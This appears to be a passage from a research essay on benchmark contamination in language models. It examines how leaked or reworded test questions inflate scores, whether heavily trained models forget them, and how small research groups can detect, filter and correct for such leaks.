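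The active count determines how much compute the training takes. For memorisation, the total is probably the better guide, because the experts that a given token skips can still store other text. The total also reflects how much text each parameter has processed. If a model has $N$ parameters and uses $N_a$ of them per token, then over a run of $D$ tokens the average parameter processes $D \times N_a/N$ tokens. For Trinity Large that is about 550 billion, or 2.1 times the compute-optimal amount for a 13B model. This is the same multiple as the one based on total parameters, since

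$$\frac{D\,N_a/N}{20\,N_a} = \frac{D}{20\,N}.$$

Some experimental evidence supports using the total parameter count. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense models with mixtures of experts that have about the same number of active parameters and the same token budget. At the largest scale, a dense 1B model and a mixture with 8.5B total parameters both get 20 billion tokens. The mixtures overfit more to repeated data, whereas the two kinds of model should overfit about equally if only active parameters mattered. However, these experiments repeat scarce training data rather than plant a small leak in a large body of fresh text.

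The first premise holds for small and mid-sized models but not for Llama 3 405B, and probably not for Trinity Large. In the 124M model, the gap for benchmark questions with 144 copies closed after further training on five times the compute-optimal amount of clean text. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 40 trillion tokens, far more than were used in its whole training run.

The effect of a few leaked copies could still fade. OLMo-7B lost 87% of the effect of four copies within about 0.7 times its compute-optimal number of training tokens. For the 405B model, the same ratio gives 5.7 trillion tokens. If the ratio holds for a model nearly 60 times as large, four copies seen in the first 60% of the run had time to lose most of their effect. The effect of many copies spread over the whole run is less likely to disappear. The 8B Hubble model trained on more than three times its compute-optimal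 number of tokens and still gained roughly 21 points on MMLU questions that it had seen 16 times.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the parameter and token counts of their current leading models. Some of Meta's Llama 4 runs used 30 trillion tokens. That gives a multiple of five for a model with 300 billion total parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would need 100 trillion tokens to reach the same multiple.

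### Whether copies multiply with the corpus

Developers search their training data for strings that match benchmark questions and delete the matches, so the number of exact copies may grow more slowly than the corpus. But many remain. Singh and colleagues found that in 8 of 13 benchmarks, more than half of the questions overlapped with the training data of the first Llama models in a way that seemed to raise scores. For the Pile, a smaller collection, this was true of about four benchmarks.

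That comparison partly reflects the models as well as the corpora. The researchers chose their matching thresholds by looking for a gain in scores, so a question counted as contaminated only if models seemed to benefit from that kind of match. The Pile contains many strings from MATH, GSM8K and MBPP, but the Pythia models trained on it showed no gain, so the published contamination count for these benchmarks is zero.

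Filters that match strings can't find reworded test questions or equivalent questions written independently. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls such texts semantic duplicates. The researchers searched for them in 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, and in all the data used to fine-tune its instruction-following version. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test question, they took the 100 training texts with the closest embeddings and asked a language model whether any was a duplicate.

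The researchers found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems (the first version of the paper gave 78%). For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same thing. When the researchers checked only the closest text for each CodeForces question, they found duplicates for just 28% of the questions, so checking even more texts per question would probably raise the share above 76%.

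Semantic duplicates undermine the second premise because people write many of them independently of the benchmark. Programmers keep writing functions that flatten lists, whether or not they have heard of MBPP. If such functions make up a fixed proportion of new web text, a larger corpus doesn't dilute them.

The frequency of these duplicates is much less certain. The researchers estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP task. MBPP's test set has 257 tasks, so roughly one training text in ten would duplicate at least one of them, unless many texts match several tasks. That seems far too high for a general corpus, and suggests that the language model counted loose matches as duplicates.

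Large models can still reproduce long passages from some popular books, even after training on trillions of tokens of other text. Llama 3.1 70B, which trained on over ten times its compute-optimal amount of data, is one example. This doesn't contradict the finding that the effect of a few copies of a test question can fade. People quote a famous novel on thousands of pages, so its sentences recur throughout training, and each occurrence reinforces the model's memorization of them. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization also depends on repetition in much smaller models. A benchmark question that people copy as often as a famous paragraph should also stay memorized.

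### Leaks in the last stage of training

The third premise fails most clearly in Olmo 3. The researchers who searched its training data found exact copies of puzzles from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the data for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training for the instruction-following model, so no clean pretraining text follows it. At least 49.5% of the puzzles had leaked, including at least 70% of those with grids four by four or larger. Olmo 3's developers had reported the model's score on this benchmark.

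That score was 18% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after a stage that trains on preferred and rejected answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no copies in the data for the middle stage, so they attribute the first increase to better reasoning and the second to the leak. If the leak caused all 4.5 points of the second increase, it raised the score on the leaked puzzles by about 9 points.

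The leak is better established than its effect, because reinforcement learning on other puzzles might also have produced some of that increase, just as the middle stage added 10 points without a leak. Comparing the leaked puzzles with the rest wouldn't isolate the leak's effect, because the larger grids leaked more often and are also harder.

Semantic duplicates also occur late in training. The researchers found duplicates of MBPP tasks in all five of the Olmo 3 datasets they searched, which ranged from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The estimate based on weight decay, that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its data, does not cover duplicates seen later in training.

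### Whether a reworded question works like a leak

The fourth premise matters mainly if models gain from rewordings. To test whether they do, the same researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. In MuSR, the first benchmark in the table, the model has to solve murder mysteries from long stories.

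| Benchmark | Training material | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | none | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
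| MBPP | none | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

(The rows without training give one score for the whole benchmark.)

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised the score by up to 22 points, as much as exact copies did. But the score rose equally on the half of MuSR that the model had not seen in any form, so the contamination gap is close to zero and the gain can't have come from remembering particular answers. A likely reason is that the training material included step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. Olmo 3 could learn from these how to work through a MuSR mystery, and the skill carried over to other MuSR mysteries but not to the related detective benchmark.

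Exact copies of MBPP had the opposite effect, with a contamination gap of 14 points and hardly any improvement on the unseen half. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates didn't help, and one kind made the model worse. Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted paraphrased MMLU questions during pretraining and also found no benefit. How much a rewording helps seems to depend on the task and on whether the text includes a worked solution.

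The researchers then tested a level of contamination they considered realistic, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR questions. Olmo 3 scored about 17 points higher on the duplicated questions than a model fine-tuned only on clean examples. The gain on the other questions is less certain, since it was about 4 points in the first version of the paper and 11 in the revised one.

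This dose comes from the rate of 4 in 10,000, so if that rate is too high, the dose is too. The duplicates also came at the very end of training, and it is still unknown whether a model forgets semantic duplicates from early in pretraining as quickly as it forgets exact copies.

### Practising the task is not a leak

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the term "training on the test task" for training on material that resembles a benchmark without containing its questions. For example, a developer can prepare a model for a multiple-choice science test by training it on thousands of other multiple-choice science questions. The model may become better at science, or only more used to the format, but it hasn't seen the test's answers.

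The MuSR result is closer to the effect of practice than to that of a leak, even though the training material was an exact copy of half the test, because the gain extended to the held-out questions. Comparing leaked and held-out questions can't detect a gain that both share. The experiments on forgetting also provide little evidence about such gains, since they measured how long models remember particular questions. Developers add practice material on purpose, so it also tends to come late in training and in large amounts.

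If newer models have practised a type of question and older ones haven't, part of the difference between their scores reflects that practice rather than a broader ability, which can mislead a forecaster. Holding back the test questions doesn't remove this part, but testing on a different kind of task might.

### What developers have reported

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that "contamination overall has very little effect on the reported results". It had searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each test question. According to Singh and colleagues, such checks can miss contamination that matters. They found that 68% of PiQA questions shared a run of 8 tokens with the training data of the largest Llama 1 model, but only 34% shared a run of 10. The model also seemed to benefit from the overlap on the questions that shared 8 tokens but not 10. Fifty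 characters of English are usually about ten tokens or more, so OpenAI may have classed many such questions as clean.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported much larger effects for Llama 3. Like Singh and colleagues, Meta estimated the gains by comparing accuracy on the whole benchmark with accuracy on the questions without overlap. It flagged a question if enough of its tokens were in eight-token sequences that also appeared in the training corpus. For each benchmark, Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain.

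| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PiQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

At face value, these figures contradict the claim that overtrained models forget leaks. The three models have Chinchilla multiples of about 94, 11 and 1.9. But the figures don't look like the effects of a leak. In the controlled experiments, larger models trained on the same data gained much more from the same leak, yet the estimates for HellaSwag and PiQA are almost the same for all three sizes. The ceiling effect can't explain this for PiQA, because the models' overall scores were also close, at 81%, 84% and 86%.

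A difference in difficulty would explain it better, because easier flagged questions would raise the estimate for every model. A question made up of common phrases is more likely to share eight tokens in a row with some web page. The model is also likely to give those phrases a high probability, and scoring on PiQA and HellaSwag depends on that probability. Singh and colleagues suspect this is why even unrelated matches seem to raise scores on these two benchmarks.

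BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, does show a gain that grows with model size, but only 5% of its questions were left as the clean comparison. Subtracting the estimated gains from the overall scores gives the accuracy on that 5%, which is 38% for the 8B model, 46% for the 70B model and 45% for the 405B model. If these questions were typical, the 405B model would be no better than the 70B model at clean reasoning questions. Yet on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 405B model scored 62% and the 70B model scored 54%. The few clean questions more likely come from unusual tasks that are hard for all three models.

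### Which models seem to benefit

Singh and colleagues compared four of the first Llama models, from 7B to 65B parameters, with three Pythia models of up to 12B. They estimated that contamination raised the 65B model's scores by 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PiQA. Most gains for the Pythia models were between 2 and 8 points. In about half of the comparisons within a family, larger models gained more. On TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PiQA, larger Llama models gained less from contamination, probably because they already did well without it.

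This agrees with the controlled experiments, where a leak has more effect on a larger model until that model nears the top of the scale. But an example from Singh and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell memory from ability. In one GSM8K problem, the model has to work out how many wheels are left over after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest match in the training data was "cars and 73 motorcycles", preceded by a different number. The 33B and 65B models solved the problem, but the 7B and 13B models did not. Singh and colleagues think the match probably helped, but larger models are also better at arithmetic, and the matching phrase doesn't contain the answer.

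Differences in difficulty can also hide a real effect of contamination. If the flagged questions are harder than the rest, a leak that raises scores on them by ten points may only bring those scores up to the level of the others, making the estimated gain zero. Separating the effect of the leak from that of difficulty would require each question's score from an otherwise identical model trained without the leaked material. Developers rarely have such a model at this size, and Singh and colleagues describe their own results as correlational.

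### Comparing one benchmark with another

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for inflation in frontier models without sorting questions into leaked and clean. They used AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition that took place in early 2025. Models released before it can't have trained on its questions, while later ones may have. The older MATH-500 served as a measure of each model's general mathematical ability. They fitted

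$$\text{logit}(\text{AIME}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(\text{MATH-500}) + \gamma \times \text{released after AIME 2025}.$$

The logit of an accuracy $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A positive $\gamma$ means newer models do better on AIME than would be expected from their MATH-500 scores.

Among 90 results, $\gamma$ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear sign of inflation but that a modest effect is possible. Both groups of models answered the same AIME questions, so question difficulty can't bias this result as it can bias Meta's estimates.

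Other changes between the two groups could affect $\gamma$. Newer models have probably had more practice at competition mathematics, which could raise $\gamma$ without any leak. If newer models have also seen more leaked MATH-500 questions, that could lower $\gamma$, because a higher MATH-500 score raises the predicted AIME score. This is a serious possibility, since Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite over half of MATH-500. The test would detect a large, widespread inflation of newer models' AIME scores if nothing else cancelled it out, but it would not detect an inflation of two or three points.

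### Results on unpublished problems

A high score on problems that have never been public is better evidence of ability, because it doesn't depend on whether models forget. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics from specialists. The answers are hard to guess and, as far as the researchers know, were previously unpublished. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

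OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 in both conditions. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

Many of the problems are altered versions of published calculations, so repeating the published result gives the wrong answer. One problem involves calculating a quantity in a black-hole model with four spacetime dimensions, but the paper explaining the method uses five. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found that paper and applied its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Astra and Opus correctly adapted the calculation to four dimensions.

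Some contributors had used AI tools while working on their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers reached a developer's training data. But a leak large enough to explain 46 or 49 correct answers is very unlikely. The team also ran each model only once in each condition, and with 50 problems a score of 98% is compatible with a true success rate of about 90%.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 problems based on published results and 43 problems with changed theoretical conditions. The models scored between 49% and 68% on the first set. On the second, without access to outside sources, they scored between 19% and 74%. The best score was no lower on the changed problems, but the worst was much lower. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but one would expect this pattern if weaker models relied more on derivations they had seen.

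Results on fresh problems measure what a model can do, but they don't show how much contamination raised its scores on older benchmarks. A model could solve nearly all of TheoPhysEval even if contamination had added three points to its MMLU score. The fresh result is enough for a forecaster who wants to know whether AI can carry out research-level calculations, but not for one who wants the slope of MMLU scores over several years, because older models were never run on the new test.

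TheoPhysEval also provides indirect evidence about forgetting. Most models did about as well without web search as with it, although many problems need detailed formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Such papers have far fewer copies online than a popular novel, so frontier models evidently retain much material that isn't widely copied. But later papers restate and use the same formulas, so a model has many related texts to learn from, and a strong model can sometimes rederive a formula. An isolated test question has neither advantage, so models may still forget it even if they retain the formulas.

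## What it means for small-scale research

Small research groups can rarely afford the long training runs in which the effect of a leak fades. They train small models at or near the compute-optimal ratio, repeat a limited amount of data, briefly continue training a published model, or only fine-tune one. In all these cases, the model trains on little new text after a leak. The controlled experiments also apply more directly to small projects than to frontier models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* lists its maximum model size of 344M parameters as a limitation, but this limitation matters little to a group whose models are no larger.

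### How a leak steepens a scaling curve

Researchers often train a few small models, fit a curve to their scores and extrapolate it to a larger model. Leaked benchmark questions can make this curve too steep. In compute-optimal runs by Bordt and colleagues, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 42.2% at 124M parameters to 52.1% at 1.6B, a gain of about 10 points. On questions leaked four times, it rose from 48.1% to 67.6%, a gain of nearly 20. A researcher who didn't know about the leak would think that scale helped about twice as much as it did.

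Suppose the researcher had stopped at 774M parameters and predicted the 1.6B model's score by extending a straight line through the 124M and 774M results, with model size on a logarithmic scale.

| Questions | 124M | 774M | Forecast for 1.6B | Actual result at 1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out | 42.2% | 49.2% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| Leaked four times | 48.1% | 64.8% | 71.4% | 67.6% |

The forecast from held-out questions is almost exact. The forecast from leaked questions is 19 points above the larger model's accuracy on held-out questions. It is also nearly 4 points above the larger model's accuracy on leaked questions, because the gap between leaked and held-out accuracy stopped growing after 774M.

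The error is smaller when only part of the benchmark has leaked. If 30% of the questions had leaked four times, the apparent gain from 124M to 1.6B would be 12.7 points, about 30% too large. A very heavy leak hides the gain from scale. On questions with 144 copies, where every model was near the ceiling, accuracy fell by one point over the same range, so larger models would seem no better.

Forecasts also go wrong when the target model is trained for much longer. The 1.5B model that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained on seven times the compute-optimal amount of data got 55% of held-out questions right and about 56% of questions that had leaked into its training data four times. It scored more than 11 points lower on leaked questions than the compute-optimal 1.6B model, although its held-out accuracy was 3 points higher. The exact difference means little because the two studies used different training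 text and question formats, but a forecaster who looked only at the leaked questions could easily mistake the fading effect of a leak for slower progress.

In these examples, every model was trained on the same number of copies. When researchers draw training sets of different sizes from one corpus, the larger models get larger sets, which contain more copies. Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu for their 44,000 questions. Most had no significant overlap with the corpus, and those that did came mainly from BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy and usually had fewer than ten close matches. A question with eight copies in the corpus would appear 0.2 times on average in the 2.5 billion tokens used to train a compute-optimal 124M model, but 2.6 times in the 32 billion tokens used for a 1.6B model. Each copy would also affect the larger model more, so a natural leak could steepen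 the curve more than a planted one, but only for the minority of questions that leaked.

Small models also score close to zero on hard benchmarks, so researchers may track the loss on the reference solutions instead of accuracy. This makes a forecast more sensitive to contamination, since in the MATH experiments it took far fewer copies to change the loss than to change the scores.

### Comparing two datasets

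Suppose a group trains a 774M model on each of two equally good datasets, one of which contains four copies of every test question. The model trained on the clean dataset would score about 49% and the other about 65%, so the group would conclude that the contaminated dataset was better by nearly 16 points. Even one copy of each question could decide a close comparison. Bordt and colleagues roughly estimate that a single copy adds up to 3 points, which is about as much as their clean models gained from doubling both model size (from 774M to 1.6B parameters) and data.

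If the clean dataset were really 2 points better, a leak that added 3 points to the other dataset's score would make the clean one score 1 point lower. The group might then choose the wrong dataset for a long final run, where the benefit of the leak would fade but the dataset would still be worse. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes may not reveal the mistake. The score gap from four copies of the test data grew with model size up to 774M parameters, so the contaminated dataset would also appear to scale better.

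Data filtering can create this kind of difference by accident. Neural quality filters select the web pages that a trained classifier rates highly. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, found that some of these filters raise the share of leaked benchmark samples in the training mix. A likely reason is that test questions resemble the educational text these filters favour.

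A dataset that contains the answers to one benchmark can also raise a model's score on another. When Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B on the answers to ARC-Easy, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, rose by 6.2 points.

### Repeating a small corpus

A group that runs out of fresh text can train on the same data several times, but this may weaken forgetting, as it did in the extreme case that Bordt and colleagues tested.

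Repetition does more damage if the leak is in the repeated part of the data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* describes models with 34M to 344M parameters, trained on data in which repeated documents always made up 10% of the tokens but the number of repeats varied. The loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 1,400 for the 34M model and 155 for the 344M model. At its worst setting, the 344M model did only as well as a model trained without repetition on about two thirds of the compute. That figure is approximate because it comes from a curve with three adjustable values fitted to six models.

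In the compute-optimal 344M run, 155 repeats correspond to a pool of about 4.4 million tokens. A benchmark of 10,000 short questions, about 0.5 million tokens, would easily fit in that pool, and the model would see each question 155 times. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a 350M model that saw 144 copies of each leaked question got 95.5% of them right. The benchmark score could therefore rise sharply while the model got worse at predicting new text.

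### Continuing from a published checkpoint

The OLMo experiments apply to groups that continue training an existing model. OLMo-7B lost most of the effect of four leaked copies after about 100 billion further tokens. If a project adds only a few billion tokens and they include leaked benchmark data, much of the effect could remain when training ends.

The starting model may also have been contaminated before the project began. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, with none of these in the prompt.

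| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K recited | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with recited questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

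OpenBookQA tests elementary science, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The evidence of a leak is strong, because ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order and reproduced a typo in one of them.

Marking the recited questions wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last, but this doesn't show that it is the weakest model, because it could have solved some of those questions without the leak. On OpenBookQA, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%, but ERNIE got about 97% of the questions it hadn't recited right, and these made up only 14.6% of the benchmark. It may be good at the benchmark, or it may have memorised more questions than it recited. Recitation is a strict test, so the zeros in the table don't prove that the other models are uncontaminated.

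A small group can run this check with little compute because it needs no training. If a base model fails it, the group can learn little from comparing two fine-tuning methods on that benchmark, even though both methods start from the same leak. For example, ERNIE already scores 100% on HumanEval, so neither method could improve its score. A base model with no visible gap can also be a problem, since *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* found gaps of up to 4 points after clean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

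### Leaks during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the last training stage in many small projects, so no later training weakens the effect of a leak there. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%. The run with about 1,250 leaked questions therefore improved on the first run by more than half as much as the run with 80 times as much clean data. There were no held-out questions, so some of the gain from the leaked questions could be real learning.

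Singh separated the two in LeakScale (September 2026), the experiment with made-up facts. He trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters that leave the original model unchanged, for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each task gave a key and four possible values, and only a fictitious registry linked the key to the right value, so a model that had not seen the registry entry could only guess. For each model and type of task, he trained one adapter on the entries for half of the 1,024 tasks and another on the rest, so he could compare every task with and without the leak. Each entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats.

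| Model and task | Accuracy without leak | Accuracy with leak | Gain | Gain after paraphrase | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Gains are in percentage points. For the last column, Singh renamed the tables and columns in the database tasks and the data fields in the Python tasks. On average, nearly all the gain remained after paraphrasing and about two thirds remained after renaming. But the key stayed the same in every version, so the model could still use it to recall the answer. An ordinary test question has no such key, so a model may be less able to recall its answer after rewording.

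The gains are modest for facts that appeared 64 times. One likely reason is that Singh used the adapters at a scale of 0.28 to 0.44, which would weaken their influence on the model. The figures are good evidence that a fine-tuning leak raises scores, but not of how much it would raise them in a typical project.

### Predicting what fine-tuning will memorise

A group that controls its fine-tuning data can look for texts that a model is likely to memorise before training on them. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned three small base models on a million sequences from each of six sources, including web pages, code, emails and chatbot conversations. They counted a sequence as memorised if the fine-tuned model could reproduce its second 50 tokens after seeing the first 50, and excluded sequences that the base model could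 already reproduce.

They then trained a classifier to predict these results from the base model alone. Its inputs were how well the text compresses, how high and how uneven the base model's loss on the text is, and how much that loss falls after one training step on it. For Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.999, depending on the source. A classifier trained on one source or model family also worked well on most others.

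Removing the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the share of code sequences it memorised from 3.7% to 1.9%. It also eliminated nearly all memorisation of web pages, books and mathematical text. Removing a random 10% produced a relative change in the memorisation rate of at most 7%. Removing the high-risk sequences changed accuracy on five standard benchmarks by at most 1.7 points.

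Larger models also memorised more during fine-tuning. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the share of memorised sequences by about 2.5 for conversations and 6.8 for web pages. The 14B model memorised over 90% of what the 0.5B model did, plus much more. Researchers can therefore use a small model to find some of what a larger one will memorise. A classifier trained on the 0.5B model predicted what the 14B model memorised with an AUROC of 0.965 for web pages, but only 0.734 for conversations.

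The method requires one fine-tuning run to train the classifier, plus a forward and backward pass through the base model for each new sequence. It won't find every harmful leak, because a leaked question can raise accuracy long before a model can reproduce 50 tokens of it. Borkar and colleagues also didn't test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Filtering the training data

Searching for exact copies is usually the easiest precaution, and for some public corpora researchers can do most of it with an existing search index. *Gaperon* looked up MMLU questions in such an index and used the number of matches as a rough measure of contamination.

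Finding near-duplicates takes more computing than finding exact matches. Bordt and colleagues used fuzzy matching to compare their benchmark questions with one another, but their code was too slow to compare the questions with the whole training corpus, so for that they searched for the longest shared string. Borkar and colleagues used a faster approximation, which gives each text a short fingerprint and compares only texts whose fingerprints partly match.

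Neither method reliably finds reworded questions. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a 13B Llama 2 model's accuracy by more than 20 points. Filtering out benchmark questions also leaves in the documents they were based on. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private genomics test based on published case reports. A model can learn the answers from the reports even though nobody leaked the test. And if a group starts from a base model that someone else trained, it can't filter that model's training data. For such cases, Angulo and colleagues recommend recording the contamination status as unknown.

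### Holding out part of the benchmark

If a group finds test questions in its own corpus, it can measure their effect by deleting the matches for a random half of the benchmark and comparing accuracy on the two halves. This needs no additional training run, but it needs many questions. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±6 points.

For fine-tuning, a group can copy the LeakScale design and train two adapters, each on a different half of the leaked questions. This doubles the training compute, but each question can then be compared between the adapter that trained on it and the one that didn't, so differences in difficulty between the halves no longer matter.

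Near-duplicates or shared facts can still make the gap too small. Training on ARC-Easy raised scores on ARC-Challenge by 6 points, so this spillover can happen even between separate benchmarks. A private test set avoids copies of the questions, but Angulo and colleagues stress that it doesn't protect against published source material or familiar question patterns.

### Several experiments in one training run

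A group that wants to measure contamination directly can add benchmark questions to the training data, repeating some more often than others, and can run other experiments in the same training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk used a single run for their 1.5B model; ten separate runs would have taken ten times as much compute. Sharing a run matters less for very small models. A compute-optimal 124M run takes about a thousandth of the compute of that 1.5B run, so a group may be able to train a separate model for each experiment, along with an uncontaminated one for comparison.

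Bordt and Pawelczyk test for interference beforehand with short training runs, one for each experiment, that all start from the same partly trained model. In each run, they replace about 1% of the data with one experiment's texts, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. A final short run includes the texts of every experiment. If the texts of experiment A change the outcome of experiment B, the two shouldn't share a run.

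The test detected the link between ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, so low sensitivity is unlikely to be the only reason it found no interference among the ten experiments. The experiments also barely changed the model's general performance. Its accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions was 55.2%, versus 55.5% for the original OLMo-2-1B at the same stage.

A short test can miss interference that builds up slowly, and Bordt and Pawelczyk say such a test didn't suit their experiment on word-for-word memorisation. They advise against combining experiments that replace a large share of the data, and urge caution when two experiments target similar behaviour.

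### Planting questions to correct a score

Planted questions can also help correct a contaminated score. Wei, Li and colleagues insert some test questions a known number of times and compute a membership score for each. Their best-performing version uses Min-K%++, which averages over the least probable tokens in a text, after adjusting for how uncertain the model was at each point. They compare the planted questions with held-out ones to learn how to convert this score into a probability $p_i$ that question $i$ leaked.

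Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model answered question $i$ correctly and 0 if it didn't. The weighting estimator gives less weight to questions that probably leaked:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

This works if the leaked questions are about as difficult as the rest. If the hard questions leaked more often, reducing their weight makes the test too easy. The combined estimator therefore also uses $c_i$, the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak:

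$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[p_i\,c_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\right].$$

The researchers estimate $c_i$ from how confident another language model is in the right answer.

For example, a model gets three of four questions right, for a score of 75%. One right answer looks leaked, with $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$. The other three questions have $p = 0.1$, with $c = 0.6$ for the two right answers and 0.4 for the wrong one. The weighting estimator gives 68% and the combined estimator gives 58%.

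Wei, Li and colleagues tested the corrections on the 8B Hubble model, where the clean twin's accuracy is known. The table gives the typical error for MMLU, in percentage points, when 30% of the questions had leaked. In the last two columns, the leaked questions had 64 or 256 copies and were either easy or hard for the clean model.

| Correction | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy questions leaked | Hard questions leaked |
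|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The combined estimator did very well when the leaked questions were chosen at random and repeated many times. When each leaked question appeared only once, there was little to correct, and the membership score could hardly detect the leak. When the easy questions leaked, both corrections made the result much worse, because the model would have answered those questions correctly anyway. When the hard questions leaked, a large error remained.

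About 10 planted questions were enough to calibrate $p_i$, whereas $c_i$ needed several hundred clean ones. The planted text doesn't have to come from the same benchmark. Calibrating on planted Wikipedia passages cut the weighting estimator's error on heavily leaked PopQA questions from 24.0 points to 5.8. But after a single-copy leak of HellaSwag, the same approach raised the error from 0.9 points to 5.7, so a group should look for signs of a heavy leak before applying the correction. Wei, Li and colleagues tested only exact copies and a single 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, so the calibration may work differently for paraphrases or much smaller models.

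### Testing on reworded questions

Rewriting the test doesn't require access to the training data, so it also works for downloaded models, but researchers have to write new versions and check that their answers are right. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 programming tasks before and after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Familiarity with the original tasks could explain the drops, but the new versions may also be harder.

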